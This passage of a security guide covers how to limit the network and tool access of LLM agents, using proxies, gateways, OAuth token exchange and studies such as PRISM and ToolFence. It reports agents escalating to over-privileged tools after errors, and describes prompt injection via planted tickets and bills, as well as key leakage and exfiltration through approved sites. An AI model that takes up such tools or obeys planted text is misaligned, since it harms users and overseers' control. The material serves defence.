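The code-repair company can choose a different method for each site. A name rule is enough for a site that has its own addresses and accepts no uploads from strangers. Decryption is justified where one site serves many customers, or where the agent would otherwise have to hold a key.

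### Keys that the agent never holds

All three types of agent need a key for the model endpoint. In its tests, NVIDIA found keys in agents' environment variables, configuration files and command histories. Blocking outbound connections didn't always protect the keys, because in several cases the red team got the agent to reveal them in the chat window, which was a permitted channel.

A proxy that decrypts requests can add the key itself, so the agent's pod doesn't need to hold it. Lens' *Credential Bindings* and Docker's *Manage credentials* describe much the same sequence. The agent sends a request with a placeholder for the key. The proxy finds the rule for that site, decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* points out that a leaked placeholder is of little use to an outsider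 because it works only behind the proxy.

The proxy might add the key to requests it shouldn't. A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone else, and Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy which adds credentials to any request is a confused deputy "waiting for instructions". For example, the model supplier might also let customers download files from earlier runs through the same site with the same key. If the proxy adds the key to every request sent to that site, a hijacked reader can fetch other agents' files without seeing the key.

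The rule for each key should therefore cover more than the site's name. An example from fnox, a tool for managing secrets, shows how narrow it can be:

- Secret: a GitHub token
- Site: api.github.com
- Header: Authorization
- Methods: GET, POST and PATCH
- Paths: everything under /repos/example/

The tool adds the token only to requests that match all of these, and by default it refuses requests to sites that have no rule. For the model endpoint, the code-repair company could allow only POST requests to the path that runs the model. The proxy should refuse other requests to the same site rather than forward them without the key.

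Thakker adds that the proxy must check which agent is calling and give each one only the access it needs. If the readers' proxy held a token for submitting code, the readers could submit code. He prefers a proxy that obtains a new, short-lived credential for each call, but accepts that some services take only fixed keys, which only a proxy can keep out of the agent. NVIDIA also recommends short-lived tokens with narrow rights, revoked as soon as the task is complete.

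This makes the proxy a more valuable target, because it holds every key and can read every request. Thakker warns that storing secrets on the same host as the agent only moves them. Docker and Nous Research run their proxies on the computer that hosts the sandbox. That is reasonable on a developer's laptop, but it protects the keys only as long as the agent can't break out of the sandbox. A company with a cluster can put the proxy on a separate machine.

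### Data that leaves through allowed sites

Every request reveals something to the site that receives it, even if only which page the agent requested. The search engine in CNCF's trial has to accept whatever text the agent types, and a code-hosting site has to accept files. A default-deny list limits which sites can receive the company's data, but the agent can still send data to any site on the list.

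This matters most on sites that anyone can join. A rule for github.com covers the company's own repositories and those of everyone else with an account. Approving a site, in Thakker's words, means "trusting the platform, not everything people can write on it". eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that researchers got sensitive data out of a restricted agent sandbox through approved services, including GitHub and a public package registry.

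Thakker assesses an agent's network access by checking whether the agent has private data, content from people outside the company, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data after reading a single malicious ticket. Fixers have all three: they hold the company's code, work from findings based on outsiders' fault reports, and can reach a public registry. The company can't take away the code or the findings, so it has to limit which outside sites fixers can reach.

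**Read-only mirrors.** The company can keep its own copy of the packages it uses and remove the public registry from the fixers' list of allowed sites. Thakker says most such lists "quietly fall apart" at public registries, and that an internal copy closes most of the gap. The copy also gives the company one place to hold back new releases until somebody has reviewed them. NVIDIA recommends installing packages only from validated repositories and blocking installs from arbitrary web addresses. The mirror should be limited to a list of approved packages, because one that forwards every unknown request to the public registry still gives agents a path to the outside. If the mirror runs in the cluster, the fixers' network rule can identify both the fixers and the mirror by label. The number of network entries rises from 12 to 13, plus any the mirror needs, and the model endpoint becomes the only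 outside site the agents can reach.

Where agents must use a shared site, a decrypting proxy can restrict them to paths that belong to the company, as in the fnox example. If the proxy also replaces the credential in each request with the company's own, everything the agents do on those paths happens under the company's account. Data may still leave the cluster, but it goes somewhere the company controls and can inspect.

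**Limits on methods.** Allowing only GET requests stops an agent from uploading files or posting comments in the normal way, but it also stops Git from fetching code. This limit is the weakest of these measures on its own, because a GET request can carry data in its URL.

If agents reach outside sites only through a proxy, the proxy can look up the sites' names, and the agents need DNS only for services inside the cluster. The company can then refuse all other DNS lookups from the agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, recommends at least restricting lookups to trusted DNS servers.

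Scanning requests for secrets or suspicious text may help the company notice a leak, but Thakker wouldn't rely on it to stop one, because an attacker needs only one version of a request that the filter misses. He would instead have a person approve any outgoing data or important action before an agent that has read outsiders' content can proceed.

NVIDIA's January guidance also relies on approval. NVIDIA treats outbound controls as mandatory and recommends short lists of permitted sites and a company-wide list of forbidden sites that users can't override. For any site on neither list, the agent should ask its user every time, because an attacker could later exploit a saved approval. NVIDIA also warns that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

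That advice is for developers who watch their agents work. Nobody watches the code-repair agents, and if even 1% of them asked to reach an unlisted site, someone would have to answer 12 requests an hour, each before the agent's ten minutes ran out. It is better here to refuse unlisted sites outright, as NVIDIA recommends in its July post. Human review is more useful at the publishing step, particularly if outsiders can read the repository, because a submitted repair is then another way for data to leak. But the service submits 120 repairs an hour, so a single reviewer would have 30 seconds for each.

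## Granting access to tools and data

A network rule can let readers connect to the ticket database and keep other agents out, but it can't stop a reader from requesting all 40,000 tickets. To limit what agents do over a permitted connection, the company needs an enforcement point that reads each request. For agents, this is usually a tool gateway, a program between them and their tools that checks every call.

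*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources on how systems decide what agents may do. It argues for making this decision at each tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start of a session permits far more than any single step needs.

### One call through the gateway

Suppose reader 5e1c has to study ticket 745. The model produces a structured request, which the agent's software sends to the gateway:

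- Tool: tickets
- Operation: read
- Ticket: 745
- Fields: title, description, comments

The gateway then works through these steps:

1. It checks the reader's certificate, takes the name "code-repair/reader/5e1c" from it, and looks for that name on the revoked list.
2. It finds the rules for the group "code-repair/reader".
3. It checks the tool. Readers may use the ticket tool, but a call to the package tool would fail here.
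4. It checks the operation. Readers may read tickets but not edit or close them.
5. It checks the object by comparing 745 with the ticket number that the starter program recorded for 5e1c. A request for ticket 746 would fail here.
6. It checks the remaining arguments. The three fields are on the readers' list, but the reporter's email address isn't, so a request that included it would fail.
7. It forwards the request to the database under its own credential, returns the answer, and logs the call under the reader's full name.

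If a call fails a check, or no rule covers it, the gateway refuses the call and logs the reason.

The gateway's own credential gives access to the whole database, so the gateway could become a confused deputy like the key-adding proxy. The fifth and sixth steps guard against this. As with any proxy, the network rules must also let only the gateway connect to the database.

Checking calls one at a time doesn't catch harm that builds up over many permitted calls. The support agent in Thakker's exercise, which leaks a few records at a time, might pass every check. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this accumulation and enforcement at run time as the field's two main unsolved problems. A gateway can at least count calls, so the company could cap the number of packages a fixer downloads in one run. Reader agents don't need a cap on tickets, since each may open only one.

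### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A model chooses from a list of tools, with descriptions, that the agent's software includes in its input. The gateway can hide a tool by leaving it off this list. Hiding a tool makes unwanted calls less likely but doesn't prevent them, because a model can produce any name. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) found that one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, called tools that didn't exist in 96 of 544 runs, and in 296 after they added notes to the tool descriptions. Planted text could supply the name of a hidden tool, and a fixer could use its command line to send a request without consulting the list.

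Refusing a call works whatever the model produces. It is also the only way to limit which objects and arguments an agent can use with a tool. The readers need the ticket tool on their list, for example, and a tool list can't hide ticket 746. The drawback is that the agent loses time on refused calls.

The company should hide the tools that a group never uses and still refuse any call to them. The refusal should include the reason, such as "readers can't edit tickets", so that the model doesn't treat it as a temporary fault.

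### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits.

*Authorization* (2026) sets out the access rules for the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026. Support for these rules is optional, so installing an MCP server doesn't guarantee that it checks anyone's access rights. The rules apply to servers that clients reach over the web, while a server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment.

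MCP relies on OAuth, in which a separate authorisation server issues access tokens. A client's first call goes roughly like this:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server answers with the error code 401 and says where the client can find its authorisation details. It should also list the scopes that the client needs.
2. The client finds the authorisation server and identifies itself there.
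3. The client requests a token, stating the scopes it wants and the MCP server it will use the token with. If it acts for a user, the user approves the request in a browser.
4. The client repeats the call with the token, which it must also attach to every later request.
5. The MCP server checks the token, then runs the tool or refuses.

A scope is a short name for a permission, such as "files:read". If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should return a 403 error and name the missing scope. The client can then request a token that includes it.

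Parts of this procedure work against least privilege. A client asking for a wider token requests the new scopes along with all those it has requested before, so its rights grow with each step. If the server doesn't say which scopes a call needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the specification, the advertised list is meant to cover only basic functions, but the server's operator has to keep it short. A client that acts for itself rather than for a user may give up after a 403 instead of requesting more scopes, and the code-repair agents should give up in that case.

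A token's audience is the server that may accept it. An MCP server must refuse any token that the authorisation server didn't issue for it, so a token stolen from the ticket server is useless at the repository. This restriction matters because MCP connections may cross several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

An MCP server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. If the agents connect to the company's gateway as an MCP server, the gateway needs its own token for the ticket server behind it and can't forward the reader's. The ticket server's log will then show only the gateway, unless the gateway adds the reader's name.

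### Rights finer than a scope

The scope "tickets:read" covers every ticket. The company could create a scope for each ticket, but it would need 40,000 of them. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023, lets a client describe the rights it wants as structured data. The reader's request could contain:

- Type: ticket_access
- Locations: the ticket server
- Actions: read
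- Data types: title, description, comments
- Identifier: 745

Each service defines its own types, and the type determines which other fields may appear. The authorisation server can grant the request as is or narrow it, and the ticket server can read from the result exactly which ticket the token covers.

MCP's list of the standards it builds on doesn't include this extension, and its refusals specify required scopes rather than details of this kind, so an ordinary MCP client won't support such a request. MCP does let a server choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so the ticket server could require an extra scope for tickets marked confidential.

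The code-repair company could use the extension because it controls both its gateway and its authorisation server. But the gateway already has the ticket number from the starter program, so it is simpler to put "tickets:read" in the token and have the gateway check the number. Structured rights are more useful when another organisation's server has to apply the limit and can't consult the starter program's records.

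### The grants for readers, fixers and publishers

The company's nine grants become the following list. The gateway refuses everything else.

| Agent type | Tool | Operation | Objects | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Model | run | approved model | maximum request size |
| Reader | Repository | read a file | folders of the faulty component | one file per call |
| Reader | Tickets | read | assigned ticket | title, description and comments |
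| Fixer | Model | run | approved model | maximum request size |
| Fixer | Repository | fetch | whole repository | none |
| Fixer | Packages | download | approved packages on the mirror | maximum number per run |
| Publisher | Model | run | approved model | maximum request size |
| Publisher | Repository | fetch | whole repository | none |
| Publisher | Repository | submit | new branch named after the fault | only files in the fixer's repair, and none in the build or deployment folders |

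Git normally delivers a whole repository, so limiting readers to certain folders requires a separate tool that returns one file at a time. The gateway compares each file's path with the permitted folders. It should first resolve any ".." in the path, which moves up a folder and could lead outside the permitted ones. Someone other than the person who reported the fault must choose the component, or an outsider could pick the folders that a reader may open.

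Fixers have to build and test the software, so they get all the code. Their repairs reach the repository only through a publisher, and the last row of the table shows the limits on which files those repairs can change.

Row limits fail easily if the ticket tool accepts database queries. A query can combine tables, search every ticket for a word, or count the matches, and the gateway would have to parse the whole query to enforce the limit. A tool that accepts only a ticket number is much easier to check. If agents need to write queries, the database can apply the limit itself. PostgreSQL, for example, can add a condition to every query that restricts which rows it returns. The condition could compare each ticket's number with a setting for the current connection, but an agent that can send arbitrary commands can usually change that setting. A separate database account for each set of rows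 is safer, though hard to manage for 600 readers an hour.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) offers a general way to write such limits. Each permission combines an action with a place in a hierarchy. An agent might have permission to read "Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)" in a calendar, or the last five transactions on a credit card. A question mark stands for any value, so "Year(?)::Month(January)" means January of every year.

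AC4A intercepts each call and works out what access the call needs. It subtracts the access the agent's permissions cover and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose an agent may read the folder "src/payments" and makes a call that needs to read both "src/payments" and "src/login". The subtraction leaves "src/login", so AC4A refuses the whole call. AC4A does this calculation separately for each type of action, so permission to write never counts as permission to read.

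The application has to supply the subtraction and specify which resources each call accesses, and AC4A relies on both being correct. Information can still leak. In Sharma and Grossman's example, an agent that may see only this week's calendar can learn about next week from an event marked "weekly". The same permissions also cover agents that use web pages, where AC4A controls access to parts of a page.

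Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These case studies show that people can express and enforce such permissions on real services. They don't include attack or task success rates to compare with those of the other systems below.

### Where the permissions come from

AC4A enforces whatever permissions a user or supervisor grants, and the code-repair table likewise relies on an administrator to write it. Such a list is easy to review and always allows or always denies a given call, but the administrator may forget to include something an agent needs.

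Companies have long tried to save administrators this work through role mining, which learns roles from records of past use. The software takes a record of who used which permission and looks for groups that explain it. For agents, this has the same weakness as writing rules from observed traffic, because the record shows what an agent tried rather than what it needed.

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that finds a failed software release in the logs and files a bug report. With full access, the assistant used a command line to search the logs in 31% of runs, so choosing tools by how often they are used would keep the command line. When the researchers removed it, the assistant read a copy of the logs in cloud storage and still finished the task. When they removed the tool for reading cloud files, the assistant's success rate fell from 93% to 5%.

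PRISM learns roles from such trials instead of logs. It resets a test environment, removes some tools, runs a task and records whether the agent succeeds. After 512 runs for each test set, a model trained on the results predicts which other combinations of tools would be enough. PRISM then groups similar tasks into a few roles and removes further tools to limit what an attacker could reach. When a new task arrives, a separate program reads its description and assigns a role before the agent starts. It chose the right role 94.6% of the time.

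Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on three public sets with 325 tasks and 160 tools in total. Their measure of reachable damage, the "blast radius", is the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker who controls one tool can reach through paths where one tool's output can feed another. It uses the starting tool that gives the largest share. They also ran 486 cases from AgentDojo, a test set of attempts to hijack agents with planted text, and counted how often an agent carried out at least one high-risk action.

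| Method | Source of permissions | Tasks completed | Tools per role | Blast radius | Hijack cases with a high-risk action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | none | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% | 58.2% |
| RoleMiner | past use | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% | not given |
| GNRM | past use, allowing for noisy records | 67.8% | 19.0 | 61.7% | not given |
| Progent | policies written for each class of task | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% | 20.5% |
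| PRISM | trials with tools removed | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% | 6.1% |

Learning from past use worked badly for agents because it removed tools they rarely use but sometimes need, and kept dangerous tools they use often. The handwritten policies did much better, although Luo and colleagues wrote them themselves for a rival system. PRISM's remaining failures were mostly tasks that needed permission to change something, which no choice of role can fix.

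The number of tools is a poor measure of the danger. When Luo and colleagues left out PRISM's step for considering an attacker's paths, the system completed almost as many tasks with the same number of roles, but the blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3%.

These experiments all ran in simulations, where tools return a narrower range of results than real ones do. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM may therefore judge too many tools unnecessary, and that its roles will go out of date as the tasks change. They also averaged their results over four older models, including GPT-4o, though the results varied little among them.

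The code-repair company has only three types of agent, so it hardly needs software to find its roles, but it could still use the trials. Removing each of the nine grants in turn and running 64 test agents each time would take 576 runs, or about half an hour with 200 agents running at a time.

A policy can also come from the user's request. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to read the request and the tool definitions before the agent starts. This model is never given web pages, messages or other outside text. It writes a policy that lists the tools the task needs, the permitted effects, the order of the steps, how often each step may happen, and where the value of each important argument may come from.

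The last item stops an attack that a list of allowed tools would miss. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but a planted message tells the agent to use another account. The tool and the amount are still correct, but ToolFence blocks the payment because the account number came from the message, not the bill. This check would not help if the attacker had written the bill.

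An ordinary program, not a model, checks each call against the policy. It tracks the task's progress in a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which a step can happen only when the right markers are in place. Only the user's request or a later approved grant can create a marker that authorises an action, so text from a tool cannot authorise one. If the agent needs a step that the policy omits, a separate model reviews the proposed step. If that model grants a right, the checking program applies it to later calls as well.

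Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four sets of attacks, covering planted text, malicious tool descriptions, poisoned memory and attacks spread over many steps. ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 15 combinations of model and attack set. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, attack success fell from 21.2% to 0%, while the agent's task completion rate without attacks fell by two percentage points. In a smaller timing test, tasks took 1.63 times as long as without protection, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks where data came from.

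ToolFence's 0% and PRISM's 6.1% are not directly comparable as measures of safety, because the tests used different models and PRISM's figure counts any high-risk action, whether or not the attack achieved its goal. The two systems can work together, since PRISM selects which tools an agent gets and ToolFence checks how the agent uses them.

ToolFence derives its policy from a request, so the request must be trustworthy. In the code-repair service, outsiders write the fault reports, so a policy derived from a report would let an outsider choose the permissions. The company can trust only its own instruction to study ticket 745, and a policy derived from that would contain little more than the readers' rows in the table, with the ticket number filled in. The fixed list is therefore the best source here. Deriving a policy for each request makes more sense for a personal assistant, which might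 have to pay a bill in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon.

### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Even with a sensible list of tools, an agent may have more than one for the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which ones agents choose. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, databases and cloud infrastructure, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager by using the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the database, which skips the form's checks.

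Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error the first time the agent calls it. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a violation if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors led to many of the violations. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but in 13 more it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce violations. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

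The later study by Parkinson and colleagues used the same scenarios to test a simple remedy. They labelled each tool as "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a cost from 1 to 10. On one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, violations fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Much of this drop was only delay, because the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools worked better. The share of tasks this model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, though it still used one in 39.3% of scenarios.

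Both studies used simulated tools, and each scenario guaranteed that an ordinary tool would work on a second attempt. Real agents don't have that guarantee and may sometimes be right to switch. Even so, the results are a good reason not to leave the choice to the agent. If a group has a safe tool for a job, the gateway should block the powerful one.

The gateway can also retry calls that fail with temporary errors, so the agent never sees most of these errors. This would help cautious models as well. Without the extra instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported a failure.

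### When an agent needs more than its grant

A fixed list of rights depends on somebody knowing what an agent will need, and NIST and others doubt that anyone does. The usual solution is to give the agent few rights at first and grant more for a short time when it requests them.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites results from Yang and colleagues to illustrate how broad an agent's typical starting access can be. With one common kind of GitHub token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. An agent that summarises the open issues in one repository needs just two, both read-only.

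One proposal gives an agent a small permanent set of rights and lets it borrow others from a larger set that its owner approved in advance. Each loan has a time limit, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Loans use up a budget, and they use more of it if the right is powerful or the agent keeps asking. The agent can see how much a loan uses and can return a right early.

Some combinations of access are never allowed, including the one Thakker checks for: outsiders' text, private data and a way to send data out in the same session. Giving up access to the private data doesn't remove the risk, because the agent may still have that data in its context.

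They illustrate this with a short simulation in which an agent reads a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs low, and the system then asks the owner once about all 22 remaining requests. The system refuses outright to let the agent publish the code. They chose the simulation's values for illustration, so it shows how the rules would work but not whether agents would respond sensibly as access uses up their budget.

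For the code-repair service, extra rights lent for 20 or 60 minutes would outlast the agents, so each right should end when its agent does. If the repository is public, a publisher that has seen both private data and findings based on an outsider's report would need an exception to the ban on combinations before it could submit a repair.

Having a person approve each extra right takes time. PRISM prompts its user for confirmation when it can't tell which of two roles fits a task, which happened in 6.8% of sessions. At that rate, the code-repair service would produce about 82 requests an hour. If each took two minutes to consider, the company would need nearly three people working only on approvals. An agent that waited five minutes for an answer would lose half its lifetime.

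Another problem is approval fatigue, which NVIDIA warns about. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa report that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, though many of those requests may have been reasonable. A language model could review requests instead, as in ToolFence, but attackers may be able to mislead that model too.

The code-repair agents don't have to wait for an answer. A reader that lacks a right it needs can record the problem and stop. If the company has a rule for that case, the starter program can start a new agent in a group that has the right. Otherwise, the problem goes into a queue, where a person can handle many similar requests at once. The queue should show the ticket, the group and the refused call from the gateway's log instead of relying on the agent's explanation, which a planted instruction may have shaped.

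Microsoft faced the same choice with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems and can act on production resources. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) presents an account by two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, after the agent had been in production for a year. They use narrow scopes, short-lived credentials and human approval before the agent changes anything, but found that these were "only half the answer", because a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system.

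The vendor now assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, whether because of a poisoned log line or its own mistake. It moved the controls into the environment that runs the agent, because the agent may find a way around any control within its reach. Humans still approve irreversible actions with serious consequences. This is the vendor's description of its own product, but it comes from real use rather than a simulation.

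The same division would make it easier to review 120 repairs an hour. The gateway can let publishers submit ordinary repairs to a separate branch, where they change nothing that customers use. A person then needs to review only repairs that change files in the build or deployment folders, which the grant blocks by default. If those were 5% of repairs, the reviewer would have ten minutes for each instead of 30 seconds. This works only if outsiders can't read the branches, because nobody can take back data that a repair has made public.

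## Limiting the rights of agents that other agents create

In the code-repair service, ordinary programs start the agents, so no agent decides which kind of agent runs next. In many other systems, an agent (the parent) can divide its task and start further agents (its children) to work on the parts. Surapani and colleagues treat children as a separate layer of risk because they may have their own credentials, memories and hidden instructions.

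A hijacked parent could get around its grants in two ways. First, it could start a child in a stronger group. For instance, the gateway blocks readers from submitting code, but a reader that can start a publisher can have the publisher submit it. Second, it could give its own token to many children. Each child would then have all the parent's rights, whatever its job, and the log would show one name for all of them. NIST warns that agents sharing credentials create gaps in accountability.

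The basic safeguard is a rule that a child agent may not have any rights its parent agent lacks. A hijacked parent would ignore this rule, so the program that starts the child and the server that issues its credentials must enforce it.

### Working out a child's rights

Suppose the company adds an assistant that employees can instruct directly. Maria, a support engineer, asks it why a payment failed. The assistant starts a child agent to search the code and requests permission for the child to read and change the repository.

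| Right | Maria | Assistant | Requested for the child | Child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | yes | yes | no | no |
| Change tickets | yes | no | no | no |
| Read the repository | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change the repository | no | yes | yes | no |

The child receives only the rights that appear in all three sets:

*child's rights = user's rights ∩ parent's rights ∩ requested rights*

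That leaves the child agent with only read access to the repository. It can't change code because Maria can't, even though its parent agent can. It can't read tickets because nobody requested that right.

The company can add a fourth set, the rights that the child's type is allowed to hold. If the company defines a "searcher" type that can only read code, a searcher can't change the repository even when it works for a developer who can.

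The agents that repair faults have no user, so the rights of the agents they create depend on the other sets. Under this rule, a reader couldn't start a fixer because it lacks the fixer's right to download packages, and a fixer couldn't start a publisher because it lacks the publisher's right to submit changes. The company could create an orchestrator agent with all five rights, but anyone who hijacked it would control the whole service. It is safer to leave these handovers to ordinary programs. Agents can still start helpers that have less access than they do. For example, a reader could start two searchers that can't open tickets and have each look through a different folder.

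### The confused deputy

Maria's rights belong in the calculation because the assistant, like the key-adding proxy, could become a confused deputy. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. When a user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in that folder, it overwrote the file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

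The assistant could make the same mistake. If the repository checks only the assistant's identity, Maria can change code she has no right to change by asking the assistant to do it. The repository can refuse such requests if each one carries a signed token that identifies both Maria and the assistant.

Checking both identities doesn't stop prompt injection, the use of planted text to hijack an agent. Surapani and colleagues describe it as a variant of the confused deputy in which text with no authority of its own causes the agent to use the user's authority. Suppose a comment on ticket 745 contains an instruction to read ticket 746 as well. Maria and the assistant are both allowed to read tickets, so the request passes. Surapani and colleagues would therefore track where an instruction came from separately from who delegated authority to whom, and consider both at each tool call. ToolFence's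 check on the source of each argument is one way to track where instructions came from.

### Exchanging one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to put both identities in a token. The document is also known as RFC 8693. For Maria's request, the exchange works like this:

1. Maria logs in and receives a token that identifies her. The assistant's software receives this token with her request.
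2. The software sends it to the authorisation server as the "subject_token", which identifies the party the agent works for. It adds the assistant's own token as the "actor_token", along with the scope and audience it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks whether the assistant may act for Maria. Her token can include a "may_act" field that names a permitted actor.
4. The server issues a new token that names Maria as the subject and the assistant as the actor.

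The child repeats the exchange with the assistant's new token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. The main fields of the result could be:

```json
{
  "aud": "repository",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "repository:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "code-repair/searcher/9b2f",
    "act": { "sub": "code-repair/assistant/c40a" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. If a program leaves out the actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from Maria. The company should refuse requests from agents that leave out the actor token.

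The standard doesn't require the new token's rights to be narrower than the old one's, so the company operating the server must program it to calculate the intersection. The repository can't correct a mistake afterwards, because services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. The repository may therefore consider Maria, the scope and the searcher, but not the assistant.

A request can also cover more than its author intended. If the assistant sends one request that lists "read" and "write" along with the ticket server and the repository, it is asking for both rights at both services. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

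Token lifetimes need a separate rule. In an example by Jones and colleagues, a program exchanges a token that has 50 seconds left for one that lasts an hour. A chain of agents could use such exchanges to keep access long after the first token expired. The standard also doesn't link the two tokens after the exchange, so cancelling the parent's token doesn't cancel the child's.

The child also needs a token from its parent to make the exchange, and could misuse that token directly. In the same worked example, the tokens that the program hands in are valid only at the authorisation server. If the assistant passes such a token to the child, the repository will refuse it. The "may_act" field is less useful for short-lived children, because a child's name doesn't exist yet when Maria logs in. The server would instead need a rule for groups of agents, such as "assistants may delegate to searchers".

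### The Kagenti demonstration

Red Hat has built the first link of such a chain, from a user to an agent. Its demonstration uses Kagenti, an open-source project that finds agents running on Kubernetes and registers them. A user called Alice asks an agent called "summarizer-tech" to work on a document:

1. Alice logs in through Keycloak, a login server, and receives a token.
2. She chooses the agent, and her request goes to the service that runs the agents.
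3. A proxy beside that service intercepts the request and has Keycloak exchange her token for one that names both her and the agent.
4. The agent service sends the new token to the document service, which checks Keycloak's signature.
5. The document service asks Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates access rules, whether both Alice and the agent may open the document.

Alice belongs to the engineering and finance departments. The agents' rights come from a short list in the policy, so she gets different access through each one:

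| Agent | Departments the agent may access | Access when working for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| summarizer-tech | finance, engineering | finance, engineering |
| summarizer-hr | HR | none |
| reviewer-ops | engineering, admin | engineering |

The proxy handles the exchange, so the agents need no code for it, and the company can narrow an agent's access by changing one line of the policy.

However, Red Hat reverses the standard's order of names, making the agent the subject and Alice the actor. This works in the demonstration because its services expect that order, but a service that followed the standard would interpret the token to mean that Alice was acting for the agent. The reversed order could cause more trouble when the agent creates a child agent. If each exchange moved the earlier names one level deeper, Alice would become an earlier actor, and services would have to ignore the limits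 on her access.

No agent in the demonstration creates another. To support child agents, the policy would need to include the parent's rights as a further set, and the system would have to record which agent created each child. The demonstration covers only Red Hat's own document service, and outside services such as GitHub are left to a later post. Red Hat reports no attacks or measurements, and notes that the technologies on its blog aren't generally part of its supported products.

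### One token for a chain of calls

A tool call may pass through several internal services, for example from the gateway to the ticket server and then to the database. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that accompanies the request through all of them. NIST mentions the proposal as a way to narrow rights when agents pass them on.

When a request reaches the company's gateway, the gateway sends the caller's access token to a transaction token service, along with the purpose and details of the request. The service returns a signed transaction token, which the gateway sends on with its first internal call. Each service checks the signature, the expiry time and the trust domain, then passes the token on unchanged. For the searcher, the token could contain:

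- txn: a unique number for this transaction
- sub: Maria
- scope: read the repository
- tctx: details that must stay the same, such as the folder "src/payments"
- rctx: circumstances, such as the address the request came from
- req_wl: the workload that asked for the token
- aud and exp: the trust domain and the expiry time

Tulshibagwale and colleagues fill the main gap in ordinary token exchange by requiring that the new token's scope not exceed that of the token presented. The service must refuse the request if it can't determine the presented token's scope. They expect tokens to last minutes at most, and their sample token lasts six minutes.

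If a parent passes its transaction token to a child unchanged, the child can do everything the parent's transaction allows, so the child needs a replacement token. The token service may narrow the scope or add facts in a replacement, but it may not widen the scope or change the transaction number, the subject or the trust domain. It also may not replace an expired token. Because a replacement can outlast the original, a series of replacements could keep a transaction going, so the draft recommends limiting their number. It also warns that replacing tokens can defeat the tokens' purpose of keeping the context constant.

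The company would have to restrict which programs can start a transaction. A workload that has no incoming token, such as a scheduled job, may name the subject itself, even in an unsigned statement. A hijacked agent could use this option to name any employee, so only the starter programs should have it.

Transaction tokens also don't prove who is calling, so agents would still need their certificates. A service can block a stolen token by refusing any transaction number it has already seen. But then, if an agent used one token for ten calls to the repository, the second call would fail.

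### The state of the standards

Token exchange is an approved IETF standard, but the newer proposals are not. The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues is close to approval. Its working group has reached consensus on the 30 July 2026 version and plans to submit it for the IETF's final review in December.

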